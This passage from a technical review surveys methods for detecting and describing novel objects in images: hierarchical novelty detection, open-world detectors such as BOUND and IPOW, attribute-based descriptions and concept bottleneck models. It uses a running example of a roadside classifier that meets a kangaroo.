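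The classifier at "animal" has to learn when to favor none of its classes. Lee and colleagues train it on deer, cows and dogs with their correct labels, and on everything outside the animal branch with equal probability for each class as the target. They also use objects from outside the branch in place of new objects when they set the threshold. Cars and bicycles are a poor substitute for a new animal such as a kangaroo, which looks far more like a deer than a car or bicycle does.

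The top-down method cannot recover from an early mistake. If the first classifier labels the kangaroo "person", no later step can change the label to "animal". Lee and colleagues therefore also tried *flattening* the tree. They add an artificial class under each parent, here "new animal", "new vehicle" and "new object", and use one softmax over these three and the six known classes.

No training pictures exist for the artificial classes, so known ones have to fill in. Lee and colleagues' simpler approach is to relabel a random share of the deer pictures as "new animal", but this also teaches the network that those deer are not deer. Their better approach, *leave-one-out*, uses every deer picture three times:

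1. With all six known classes on the list, the right answer is "deer".
2. With deer removed, the right answer is "new animal", in competition with cow, dog, car, bicycle and person.
3. With the whole animal branch removed, the right answer is "new object", in competition with car, bicycle and person.

They got the best results by combining the methods, feeding the probabilities from all the top-down classifiers into a leave-one-out model. To compare methods fairly, they raised or lowered the scores of all the "new" classes until half of the known pictures received the right label, and counted how many new pictures received the right parent. The combined method placed 53.6% correctly on a collection of animals with 40 known and 10 new classes, and 43.3% on a collection of birds with 150 known and 50 new classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes, 396 parents and some 16,000 new classes,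 the figure was only 18.8%, compared with 10.9% for an older method. This measure is strict because it counts an answer one level too general as wrong, even though the answer is true.

Pyakurel and Yu (2024), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation*, found a conflict in leave-one-out training. The same deer picture pushes up the scores for both "deer" and "new animal", so the network has trouble telling them apart later. Their network instead outputs an amount of evidence $r_k$ for each class, and the class's probability is its share of the total after adding 1 to each amount:

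$$P(k) = \frac{r_k + 1}{\sum_i (r_i + 1)}$$

The training targets for $r_k + 1$ are high for the correct known class, moderate for the correct "new" class and 1 for all others. With targets of 45 and 10, two of the values they tried, a deer picture should give "deer" a probability of 45/50, or 90%. With deer removed from the list, the same picture should give "new animal" a probability of 10/15, or 67%. A real deer should therefore produce much more evidence than a kangaroo. On four collections, this approach raised the share of correctly placed new pictures by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points over Lee and colleagues' combined method. *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection* (Pyakurel and Yu, 2025) later uses the tree to improve the flag itself when new classes closely resemble known ones.

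### Choosing where to stop

A classifier can place a new object on the wrong branch of the class hierarchy, or on the right branch at the wrong level. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) provides evidence that choosing the level is harder. Its motivating example is a driving system that encounters a unicycle or a penny-farthing and should recognise it as a slow-moving vehicle.

ProHOC trains a separate network for each level of the tree, since the features that separate animals from vehicles may not be the ones that separate deer from cows. At each parent it then estimates the probability that the object is new from two signs. One is the probability $1 - \sum_i p_i$ that the more specific network gives to classes outside the branch. The other is the entropy $H$ of the probabilities inside the branch, rescaled to add up to 1, which is highest when they are equal. The two are added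 together:

$$s = H + 1 - \sum_i p_i, \qquad P(\text{new} \mid \text{animal}) = \frac{s}{s + \sum_i p_i}$$

The probabilities of deer, cow and dog for the kangaroo add up to 0.83, which leaves 0.17 outside the branch. The entropy is 1.04, so $s$ is 1.04 + 0.17 = 1.21. The probability that the kangaroo is a new animal, given that it is an animal, is therefore 1.21/(1.21 + 0.83), or 59%. Multiplying by 0.93, the probability of "animal", gives 55% for "new animal"; the same calculation gives 19% for "deer".

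The program picks the answer that should be the fewest steps from the truth on average, rather than the most probable one. Calling a cow a deer is two steps off, up to "animal" and down again, while calling it an animal is one step off. This favours general answers when the specific ones are uncertain.

Wallin and colleagues compared ProHOC with an idealised version that was told the correct level for each picture and only had to choose the class. The table gives the share of new pictures for which each version named the right class, averaged over classes:

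| Collection | Level supplied | Level chosen by ProHOC |
|---|---|---|
| varied objects from ImageNet | 72.5% | 30.3% |
| plant and animal species | 75.9% | 35.6% |
| aircraft | 67.6% | 22.7% |

The networks usually find the right branch, but ProHOC often stops at the wrong level. On the species collection, it placed about 2,800 pictures of new species exactly right and another 3,800 one step too deep on the correct branch. The roadside classifier would make this mistake if it called the kangaroo a deer.

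Stopping earlier lowers accuracy on known classes. ProHOC classified 62.5% of the known ImageNet objects correctly, compared with 79.7% for a network that always chose a leaf. Wallin and colleagues trace the loss mainly to answers that were true but too general, such as "animal" for a deer. Such an error would matter much more to a biologist counting deer than to a driver.

### Showing the familiar part

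"New animal" is more convincing if a person can see what the program based it on. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, built a network called HPnet that supplies a picture as evidence at every level of the tree. A *prototype* is a small patch of a training photograph that the network has stored as a list of feature values. HPnet has eight prototypes for each child class and compares them with every patch of a new picture. If $d$ is the distance between the features of a patch and those of a prototype, their similarity is

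$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.05 gives a similarity of about 3.0, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The best match for each prototype counts towards or against each class.

Each level has its own prototypes, so the evidence for "animal" can differ from the evidence for "deer". The prototypes for "animal" only have to distinguish animals from the other broad classes. For the kangaroo, the program might show a patch of fur from a photograph of a cow and highlight the similar patch on the kangaroo's side.

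Hase and colleagues trained HPnet on 15 ImageNet classes and tested it on 15 others from the same broad groups. It assigned 62.2% of the new pictures to the right group, compared with about 17% for guessing. An ordinary network of the same type reached 62.3%, so HPnet's prototypes made its decisions easier to inspect but no more accurate. In one example, the only vehicles in HPnet's training were ambulances, pickups and sports cars, and it classified a forklift as a vehicle mainly because of the wheel. It classified 61% of all the forklift pictures as vehicles.

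HPnet needs a second classifier to separate known vehicles from new ones before it can report "new vehicle". The network that recognised the forklift as a vehicle had not been trained on forklifts, but Hase and colleagues trained the second classifier on examples of new classes that included them. This classifier was right 73.7% of the time. A new object that nobody had anticipated, such as a kangaroo, would probably be harder to detect.

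The viewer also has to do some interpreting of the pictures. A patch showing a wheel could have matched because of the wheel's shape, its colour or the edge of the wheel arch. In the test pictures, about 79% of the patches closest to a prototype came from the right class, so roughly one in five would have been misleading evidence.

### BOUND: finding the object and placing it

All the methods so far start with a picture of one object. A car's camera shows a whole scene, so the program has to find the kangaroo before it can place it in a tree of categories. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) presents BOUND, a detector from the Technical University of Munich that does both. The motivating example is again a self-driving car, which should wait for an unknown animal but steer round unknown debris. The experiments use photographs and don't test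 driving.

BOUND starts from an existing detector that proposes 100 candidate objects per picture. During training, it matches some candidates to labelled objects and treats the rest as background. An unlabelled kangaroo in a training picture therefore trains it to ignore kangaroos. BOUND has three components that either counteract this or use the tree.

**Competition between candidates.** One part of the network scores how likely each candidate is to be an object of any kind. If the network scored every candidate separately, training would push the kangaroo towards zero along with the background. BOUND makes the candidates share a fixed budget of probability through a function called *sparsemax*. It subtracts the same amount τ from every raw score and replaces negative results with zero, with τ set so that the results add up to 1:

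$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose the raw scores are 1.2 for a deer, 1.0 for an unlabelled kangaroo, 0.1 for a bush and −1 for a patch of sky. Then τ is 0.6, and the four candidates get 60%, 40%, 0% and 0%. A softmax would give them 44%, 36%, 15% and 5%, so the bush and sky would together get a fifth of the total.

**Linked scores for parents and children.** BOUND multiplies each class's score by its parent's score, raised to a power that the network learns:

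$$\tilde{y}_c = y_c \cdot (y_{\text{parent}})^{\alpha_c}$$

With α = 1, a deer score of 0.41 and an animal score of 0.93 give 0.38. If the animal score were 0.3, the result would drop to 0.12. Mistakes about the parent therefore affect all its children, so training strongly pushes the classifier to get the parent right. The power α varies because some children are less typical. Zhang and colleagues expect a sparrow's score to depend heavily on the score for "bird", and a penguin's to depend on it less because of its unusual shape.

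When a candidate matches no labelled object, training lowers its scores for all the leaf classes but not for the parent classes. An unlabelled kangaroo may therefore still count as an animal, though not as a deer. BOUND then uses the lowest parent-class score among the labelled objects in the same picture as a threshold. If that score is 0.80 and the kangaroo scores 0.85 for "animal", BOUND treats the kangaroo as a possible object for the rest of that training step. A bush that scores 0.2 remains background.

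Two measures show how well this works. *Unknown recall* is the share of new objects in the test pictures that the detector finds and marks as unknown, and *parent accuracy* is the share of those that it assigns to the right parent. Multiplying them gives the share of all new objects that BOUND both found and placed correctly:

| Test | Unknown recall | Parent accuracy | Found and placed |
|---|---|---|---|
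| OWOD split, stage 1 | 20.9% | 29.9% | 6.2% |
| OWOD split, stage 2 | 20.6% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| OWOD split, stage 3 | 22.0% | 28.6% | 6.3% |
| OW-DETR split, stage 1 | 22.6% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| LVIS, three-level tree | 26.8% | 79.5% | 21.3% |
| LVIS, five-level tree | 26.3% | 38.1% | 10.0% |

The two splits divide the same 80 everyday classes into four groups, which the detector learns in stages. At the first stage, all the classes in the later groups are new. LVIS is a collection with about 1,200 classes, and a random third of them were new.

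On both splits, BOUND found more new objects than PROB, the best earlier detector. PROB's unknown recall at the first stage was 19.4% and 17.6%. On LVIS, PROB found more new objects than BOUND, with an unknown recall of 30.1%, but it was far worse at recognising known objects. None of the earlier detectors in the comparison predicts a parent category for a new object.

Even so, BOUND misses about four out of five new objects on the two splits, and for the driver, missing a kangaroo is worse than assigning it to the wrong broader class. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to detectors learning what an object looks like from known classes. As a result, detectors tend to miss the objects that look least familiar.

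When Zhang and colleagues replaced sparsemax with a softmax, first-stage recall on the OWOD split fell to 18.1%, and the share of objects found and placed fell from 6.2% to 4.5%. Removing the second chances or the learned powers also lowered recall, but parent accuracy rose, and the share found and placed stayed at 6.2% or 6.3%. BOUND apparently can't place the extra objects that these two components help it find in the first stage.

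### How deep the tree should be

The LVIS results show the effect of depth most clearly, because the detector and the pictures stay the same. Going from three levels to five halved parent accuracy, while recall hardly changed. Errors that build up from level to level explain only part of this drop. A program that is right 93% of the time at each level would get 80% of objects right over three levels and about 70% over five. BOUND's accuracy over five was 38.1%, so the finer distinctions must also be harder. A shallow tree also makes guessing easier. If half of all new objects were tools, a program that always answered "tool" would have a parent accuracy of 50%.

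Pyakurel and Yu found a similar pattern across different collections. When they favoured the "new" classes as strongly as possible, the share of new pictures given the right parent peaked at 72% for a four-level tree of traffic signs, 57% and 58% for two seven-level trees of birds and other animals, and 22% for a twelve-level tree of varied objects. Depth is probably not the only cause, because people design traffic signs so that their shape and colour show what kind of sign they are. Reaching these high figures also means losing accuracy on known classes, which eventually falls to zero as the "new" classes are favoured more strongly.

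How specific the category should be depends on what the user will do with the answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of someone who can't tell whether an object is a pistol or an assault rifle but can respond appropriately because they know it is a gun. "Hoofed mammal" is no more useful than "animal" to a driver who would brake for either, though it may help the person who sorts the pictures later.

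### What the tree has to contain

BOUND's parent accuracy of 4% to 5% on the OW-DETR split has a different cause. That split keeps similar classes together, so all the animals are in the first group and the foods come later. A detector that has never learned any kind of food cannot learn what "food" looks like. BOUND still found new objects at about the same rate, but Zhang and colleagues call its choice of parent for them arbitrary. If the roadside classifier knew only cars and bicycles, adding the word "animal" to its tree would not help it recognize a kangaroo as an animal. It would need to have learned at least one animal, and preferably several that look different.

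When the tree is missing the whole branch an object belongs to, the program should answer only "new object". Wallin and colleagues added this option to a tree that contained only aircraft. ProHOC then correctly classified 78% of office objects, 84% of plants and animals, and 94% of a third, mixed collection as belonging nowhere in the tree. But its average accuracy on known and new aircraft fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

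A tree can also group things that don't look alike. Most of these experiments take their trees from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. In an ImageNet tree based on it, analog and digital clocks are both timepieces, although they don't look much alike. Laptops and computer keyboards look similar but are nine steps apart in the tree. Wallin and colleagues rearranged parts of this tree by appearance before using it, and warn that their method can't be expected to work when a new class doesn't look like its relatives. Some words also have two meanings, so Zhang and colleagues had to make sure that "toaster" meant the appliance and not a person proposing a toast.

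WordNet also allows a class to have several parents. A dog, for instance, is both a canine and a domestic animal. Lee and colleagues point out that this can cause errors in the top-down method. If two children of the same parent both fit the dog, the method splits the probability between them and may stop and report something new.

Finally, the tree can be wrong. Pyakurel and Yu give the yellow-bellied flycatcher, a species their network had not learned, as an example of success. The network placed it under "Old World flycatcher", as the tree does. But the yellow-bellied flycatcher is a North American bird from a different family, the tyrant flycatchers, so the test accepted an answer that would have misled a birdwatcher.

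## Listing what it shares with known classes and what it lacks

The label "new animal" applies equally to a camel, an ostrich or a kangaroo. Attributes such as fur, hooves or a long tail narrow down what the animal could be. A program can learn to recognize these attributes from deer, cows and dogs, then check for them on an animal it has no class for.

### Describing as well as naming

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) proposed that object recognition should describe objects as well as name them. Given an unfamiliar animal, their program would output "hairy and four-legged" instead of "unknown". They listed 64 attributes covering shapes, parts and materials, such as "is cylindrical", "has wheel" and "is furry". Paid online workers then marked which attributes applied to each of about 12,000 objects from 20 everyday classes. Two workers agreed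 on only about 84% of the labels.

For the test on unfamiliar objects, the researchers collected pictures of 12 more classes, including wolves, carriages and centaurs. They chose classes that resemble the first 20 but combine the attributes differently.

The program describes each object with 9,751 numbers for its colours, textures, edges and small recurring patterns, and uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each attribute. The simplest way to train a wheel classifier is to show it everything with wheels and everything without. But nearly all the wheels in the training pictures were on metal vehicles, so a classifier could do well by detecting metal, and would then miss the wheels of a wooden carriage. Farhadi and colleagues avoided this by choosing the features within one class at a time:

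1. Take only the cars, and find a small set of features that separates cars with visible wheels from cars without.
2. Do the same for motorbikes, buses and trains.
3. Pool the selected features and train a single wheel classifier on them, using all the classes.

Cars are metal whether or not their wheels are visible, so metal features don't help in the first step and are dropped. The labels for wheels and metal had a correlation of 0.71 in the original 20 classes but only 0.17 in the 12 new ones. When classifiers were trained on all the features, their predictions for wheels and metal still had a correlation of 0.56 on the new classes. Selecting features lowered this to 0.28.

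On new pictures of the classes used in training, the attribute classifiers separated objects with an attribute from objects without it with an AUROC of 0.834. The classifiers for some attributes, such as "furry" and "snout", also worked well on classes absent from training, but those for others, such as "wing" and "door", did not.

Farhadi and colleagues also had the program report how an object differed from a typical member of its class. When they checked 752 reports of a missing attribute by hand, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing, 68.2% were correct. Of 951 reports of an unexpected attribute, only 47.3% were correct. In one error, the program mistook a road bicycle's curved handlebars for a "horn". Without the feature selection, the figures were 54.8% for missing attributes and 24.5% for unexpected ones.

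Image features have improved a lot since 2009, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current program could do. But unexpected attributes will probably remain harder to report than missing ones. They are rare by definition, so many of the ones that even an accurate classifier reports will be false alarms. For the kangaroo, the unexpected attributes are the tail and the upright stance, which are also the most useful for identifying it.

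### When nobody has described the new class

Attributes are also the basis of *zero-shot recognition*, in which a program recognises a class without having seen any pictures of it. *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) showed that this works if someone supplies the attributes of the new class. An engineer could write "kangaroo: fur, long tail, upright, no hooves", and the program would look for the description closest to the attributes it detects. Farhadi and colleagues got 32.5% accuracy on new classes this way, about the same as training on eight pictures per class with the raw features. But zero-shot recognition works only for objects that someone has described in advance.

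Wah and Belongie (2013), in *Attribute-Based Detection of Unfamiliar Classes with Humans in the Loop*, studied what happens when nobody has listed the new class's attributes. They call a class *unseen* if the program has a list of its attributes but no pictures of it, and *unfamiliar* if the program has neither. The kangaroo is unfamiliar to the roadside classifier. Similarly, a guide to North American birds might list the attributes of the indigo bunting without having any pictures of it, but it would have no entry for the kiwi, which lives in New Zealand.

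The program has a table of each known class's attributes and estimates the probability that a new picture shows each attribute.

| | Fur | Hooves | Four legs on the ground | Long tail | Upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deer | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| cow | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| dog | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| person | no | no | no | no | yes |
| car | no | no | no | no | no |
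| bicycle | no | no | no | no | no |
| **kangaroo picture** | **0.95** | **0.1** | **0.3** | **0.9** | **0.8** |

Wah and Belongie multiply the probabilities that each attribute has the value in a class's row. For "deer" this gives 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8), or about 0.0006. For "dog" it gives 0.046, the highest of the six. The probability that the object in picture $x$ is unfamiliar is then the chance that it matches none of the rows:

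$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \prod_c \bigl(1 - Z\,P(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

With the scaling term $Z$ set to 1, the result for the kangaroo is 94%. A clear picture of a deer, with values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, gets 31%. A real table needs the scaling because it has many more columns. Even if all 200 attributes matched with 95% certainty, the product of those certainties would be only about 0.00004. Wah and Belongie fit $Z$ on pictures that include some unfamiliar classes, none of which appear in the final test.

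Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the attributes vary independently. "Upright" and "four legs on the ground" don't, so the example counts the kangaroo's posture twice. A dog begging on its hind legs would produce nearly the same values as the kangaroo, so the program would flag it as new.

Wah and Belongie tested the method on bird photographs. With 20 known species and 20 unfamiliar ones from the same families, the AUROC was 0.652. With 100 known and 50 unfamiliar species, it fell to 0.572. Two standard methods that didn't use attributes scored between 0.50 and 0.52, close to guessing. Farhadi and colleagues had reached 0.6 with attributes on their 12 new classes.

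Attribute errors explain part of this weak performance. If a program gets 5% of 200 attributes wrong, it makes about ten mistakes per bird, so it can't reliably separate species that differ in fewer attributes than that. Brandt's cormorant and the red-faced cormorant differ in only three, and the program mistook one for the other even when the researchers added no errors.

### Asking a person

Because attributes have names, people can answer questions about those the program detects poorly. Wah and Belongie used earlier answers to estimate how reliable people are on each attribute. Their program then presented one question at a time and combined the answers with its own estimates.

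Detection improved markedly when the program asked first about attributes that people tend to answer with certainty, but it got worse again after about 60 answers, possibly because the later answers were less reliable. Two other methods of choosing questions started with very common attributes, such as black eyes and a plain belly. A bird that lacks an attribute most known species have is less likely to belong to any of them. Similarly, the roadside program might first ask whether the animal has four legs on the ground, since a "no" would make deer, cow and dog all less likely.

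This would be too slow for a driver, but it suits someone who sorts the flagged pictures the next morning and can answer a question about an animal's hooves without knowing its species.

### Turning the table into a sentence

A program can write a simple description by comparing the kangaroo's values with the row for "deer", the class the roadside classifier chose. If it counts values of at least 0.7 as present and values of at most 0.3 as absent, the comparison gives:

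- shared: fur
- missing: hooves, four legs on the ground
- extra: long tail, upright stance

A fixed template can turn this into "It has fur like a deer, but it has a long tail and stands upright. It does not have four legs on the ground, and no hooves are visible." The template uses "no hooves are visible" because grass may be hiding them. A value between the two thresholds would be too uncertain to mention.

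The description could be shorter if it started from "dog" instead of "deer", because in this table a dog differs from the kangaroo only in posture. Both have fur and a long tail, and neither has hooves. Cook also first compared the kangaroo to a dog.

But "hops" has no column, so better attribute classifiers couldn't put it in the sentence. Wah and Belongie assume that the list of attributes can describe every class, including unfamiliar ones. In practice, people write the list with the known classes in mind, and none of the six roadside classes hops or has a pouch. A single picture also wouldn't show hopping.

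A column can also be in the table but not work properly for new objects. The only upright class in the roadside training data is "person", so the "upright" classifier may have learned to detect clothes. Farhadi and colleagues' remedy would require pictures of people sitting or lying down, and preferably of dogs on their hind legs.

### Concept bottleneck models

In the methods so far, the attribute classifiers can be entirely separate from the network that names the object. A description may then be accurate without explaining why the network called the kangaroo a deer. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, aim to fix this by computing the class from the attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the general design, which has two parts:

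1. The first part turns the picture into a score for each *concept*, a unit or direction in the network that is meant to stand for an attribute such as "has hooves".
2. The second part takes these concept representations and predicts the class.

Engineers train the network to predict both the concepts and the class correctly. They can train the concept predictor and the class predictor together or one after the other.

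The design also lets a person correct the model. If it gives "hooves" a score of 0.2 for a deer in long grass, someone who can see a hoof can set the score to 1, and the second part will recalculate the class. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before it makes a prediction.

An ordinary concept bottleneck model can only assign an image to one of its known classes, so it needs an extra step to flag a new object.

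### IPOW: too few of the expected attributes

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) added this step in IPOW, an object detector described in *Knowing the Unknown*. Like Li and colleagues, they argue that detectors confuse new objects with known classes by relying on features that serve only to separate the known ones. For example, a detector that tells people from cats by counting legs may call a horse a cat.

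IPOW therefore splits the features of each candidate object into three parts, each with its own concepts.

*Discriminative concepts* separate the known classes. For every pair of classes, the researchers asked a large language model for the visual attribute that best distinguishes them. CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, turns each attribute into a list of numbers that IPOW can compare with the object's features. The raw score for each known class depends only on these concepts.

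*Shared concepts* are attributes that several known classes have in common. The language model generated a list of attributes shared by each pair of classes, then labeled which known classes have each one. IPOW uses 100 of these, plus 50 unnamed ones that it learns during training.

*Background concepts* describe how the surroundings of objects usually look. If they reconstruct a candidate's features poorly, the candidate probably contains an object.

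A kangaroo may have a high raw score for "deer" because it has whatever separates deer from the other known classes. IPOW corrects this by checking whether the kangaroo also has the shared attributes that a deer should have. If $\hat c_k$ is the score for shared concept $k$, and class $j$ has a set $C_j$ of such concepts, then

$$S_{\text{known}}^{j} = S_{\text{cls}}^{j}\left(\prod_{k \in C_j} \hat c_k\right)^{\eta/|C_j|}$$

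When the exponent factor η is 1, the term on the right is the geometric mean of the concept scores, which drops sharply if any of them is close to zero. Suppose the kangaroo has a raw deer score of 0.7, and a deer should have fur, hooves and four legs on the ground. The kangaroo's values of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.3 for these concepts have a geometric mean of 0.31, so its deer score falls to about 0.21. A real deer with the same raw score and values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95 would score 0.65. With the researchers' setting of η = 0.8, the kangaroo's score would fall to 0.27.

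The score for "unknown" is

$$S_{\text{unk}} = \max\bigl(S_{\text{share}},\, S_{\text{bg}}\bigr)\,\Bigl(1 - \max_j S_{\text{known}}^{j}\Bigr)$$

where $S_{\text{share}}$ is the highest shared-concept score and $S_{\text{bg}}$ measures how badly the background concepts fit. If the kangaroo's highest shared-concept score is 0.95 for fur, $S_{\text{bg}}$ is no higher and no other known class scores above 0.21, its unknown score is 0.95 × 0.79, or 0.75. Before the correction it would have been 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29, well below the 0.7 for "deer".

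The correction does not account for the kangaroo's tail or upright stance. Like the earlier scores, it could penalise a deer partly hidden by a bush as much as the kangaroo.

On the OWOD split, one of the two tests used for BOUND, IPOW's unknown recall was 50.1%, 41.9% and 46.3% at the three stages. The best earlier detector in Lv and colleagues' comparison reached 42.9%, 31.4% and 34.7%, and BOUND found 21% to 22%. Lv and colleagues allowed at most 100 candidates per picture because a detector can raise its recall by marking boxes everywhere. Adding IPOW's components one at a time shows what each contributes. "Misnamed" is the number of new objects that the detector assigned to a known class.

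| Version | Recall, stage 1 | Recall, stage 2 | Recall, stage 3 | Misnamed, stage 1 | Misnamed, stage 2 | Misnamed, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic detector | 21.8% | 14.7% | 17.7% | 6,765 | 2,543 | 1,676 |
| + extra candidate boxes | 25.9% | 19.1% | 22.4% | 8,029 | 3,897 | 2,670 |
| + discriminative concepts | 23.3% | 19.3% | 21.4% | 6,778 | 3,721 | 2,720 |
| + shared concepts | 45.4% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 6,264 | 3,746 | 2,650 |
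| + background concepts | 50.4% | 42.4% | 46.9% | 6,264 | 3,746 | 2,650 |
| + correction of known scores | 50.1% | 41.9% | 46.3% | 3,648 | 1,460 | 1,126 |

The shared concepts account for most of the new objects that IPOW finds, and the correction accounts for nearly all the reduction in misnaming. At the second and third stages, the versions without the correction misnamed more objects than the basic detector did.

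On the OW-DETR split, recall was lower, at 34.7%, 32.6% and 44.3%. Lv and colleagues attribute this to fewer concepts carrying over from one group of classes to the next.

One of the IPOW paper's example pictures from this split shows a cow that an earlier detector labeled a dog. IPOW marked the cow as unknown because it lacked some of the shared attributes of a dog. The example is puzzling, though, because "cow" and "dog" should have become known classes at the same stage of this split.

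Lv and colleagues measured how many new objects IPOW finds and misnames, but their only evidence for its explanations is a selection of pictures showing the concepts behind its decisions. Farhadi and colleagues had checked more than 1,700 of their program's reports by hand. Without a similar check, nobody can tell how often IPOW would correctly report that a new object has fur or lacks hooves.

### Attributes in pretrained detectors

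IPOW learns to find objects from labelled boxes. Another group of detectors, which includes OW-VAP (2025), builds on models that have already learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures to match image regions to phrases. The "unknown" classes in a test may therefore not be new to them. *CODE* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such detectors use attributes. A language model writes attribute phrases for the known classes, and training keeps a small set of them (25 in CODE). The detector compares each region with every phrase and combines the similarities into one score for each known class and one for "unknown". It then lowers the unknown score when a known class looks probable.

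Earlier detectors of this type multiply the unknown score by 1 minus the highest known-class probability. For the kangaroo that the softmax classified as a deer with 67% probability, the multiplier would be 0.33. CODE also uses the second-highest probability, because an object that resembles two known classes may belong to neither. It multiplies the highest probability by the difference between the top two, then subtracts the result from 1. The kangaroo's second-highest class was "dog" at 22%, so CODE's multiplier is 1 − 0.67 × (0.67 − 0.22), or 0.70. A clear deer with top probabilities of 96% and 2% would get 0.10.

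Xu and colleagues tested CODE on five specialised collections: underwater scenes, aerial photographs, video games, medical images and surgery. They measured average precision, which, unlike unknown recall, also penalises false alarms. On new objects, CODE averaged 21.7 out of 100, compared with 19.1 for PASS, the best earlier detector of this type. CODE improved most over PASS on surgery, scoring 25.7 compared with 16.6, but scored lower than PASS on video games, where the known classes look very similar.

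Adding attributes didn't always improve detection. On the underwater pictures, precision for new objects rose from 15.5 with 5 attributes to 24.7 with 25, but fell to 21.1 with 50. Lv and colleagues also found that recall dropped when they gave IPOW more than its 150 shared concepts. A longer list would allow more detailed descriptions, so the best list for detecting new objects may not be the best for describing them.

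A list of matching attributes would not fully explain why CODE flagged a scalpel, because CODE also compares regions with the stored average appearance of each known class. It raises the unknown score of regions that resemble several classes about equally. When the researchers removed this component, precision for new objects in surgery fell to 2.3.

### When a concept carries more than its name

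The same problem can occur inside a concept bottleneck model, which is designed to prevent it. A unit labelled "hooves" may also carry other information that helps predict the class, which researchers call *concept leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit labelled "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps the model predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so it is hard to notice. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone.

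Leakage looks substantial on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species and the standard test for concept bottleneck models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that people had marked in each photograph. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. Errors in the attribute labels mean that 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

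Much of the extra accuracy came from using the whole picture. When Saralajew and colleagues let each concept score depend on the entire picture, a simple classifier identified the species from the scores 72% of the time. When they restricted each score to a patch 33 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 43%.

They also examined which patches the restricted model used. Most work on CUB gives every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. With these labels, the strongest evidence for head attributes was near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest evidence for body attributes was near the body in only 18%. The model was recognising the species by its head and inferring the rest. They also tested a popular type of concept model by blurring the body part that a concept refers to. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely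 more than when they blurred a random area.

This shortcut does little harm for a known class, because an animal with a deer's head almost certainly has hooves. But a kangaroo also has a long muzzle and upright ears, so a model that infers hooves from the head might give it 0.9 for "hooves" and wrongly report that it has them. If the model inferred "four legs on the ground" in the same way, IPOW's correction would leave the deer score at 0.64, and the model would still classify the kangaroo as a deer. IPOW's training assigns shared attributes to whole classes, although Lv and colleagues' results on misnaming suggest that its concepts respond at least partly to what is in the picture.

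Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage by arguing that lists of concepts are almost never complete. A model whose list doesn't include "scales" can't recognise reptiles reliably unless it gets that information some other way. On this view, leakage is harmless if the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept. One way to encourage this separation is to train the model to predict the right class even after someone sets all its concepts to their true values.

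Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed units, trained this way, identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The two models were almost equally accurate on the concepts themselves. They also relied on mostly the same concepts, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species.

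This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a classifier of known birds, but it is less reassuring for a report on a new object because the tests used only known species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the pictures differ from those in training, as a picture of a kangaroo would differ from everything in the roadside data. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but want researchers to find out where the extra information comes from before attributing a model's accuracy to its concepts.

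*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, which is to round every concept score to yes or no before predicting the class. This leaves less room for hidden information. But if all pictures of a species have the same concept labels, the pattern of yes and no answers can still identify the species. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests with such labels, rounding lowered the accuracy recoverable from one model's concept scores only from 69.7% to 69.5%.

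Labelling the attributes separately for each picture helps more. It also makes it possible to use Farhadi and colleagues' feature selection, which needs pictures of the same class with and without the attribute. In the patch test, these labels raised the share of body attributes with evidence near the body from 18% to 46%. The share was still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs, and a description of a kangaroo depends on both.

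## Showing a difference for which there is no word

An attribute list can describe a new combination of familiar properties. "Furred, upright, long tail" fits none of the six roadside classes, although each term applies to at least one of them. But the list can't express a property that its writers left out. The roadside list includes "long tail" because cows and dogs have one, and it has no term for a tail as thick as a leg. What a program can report about that thickness depends on its network:

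- The network has a feature that responds to thick tails, and someone has named it. The program can add "thick tail" to its sentence.
- The network has the feature, but nobody has named it. The program can't put the difference into words, but it may be able to show it in a picture.
- The network has no such feature. Nothing that the program computes from the features will reveal the thickness.

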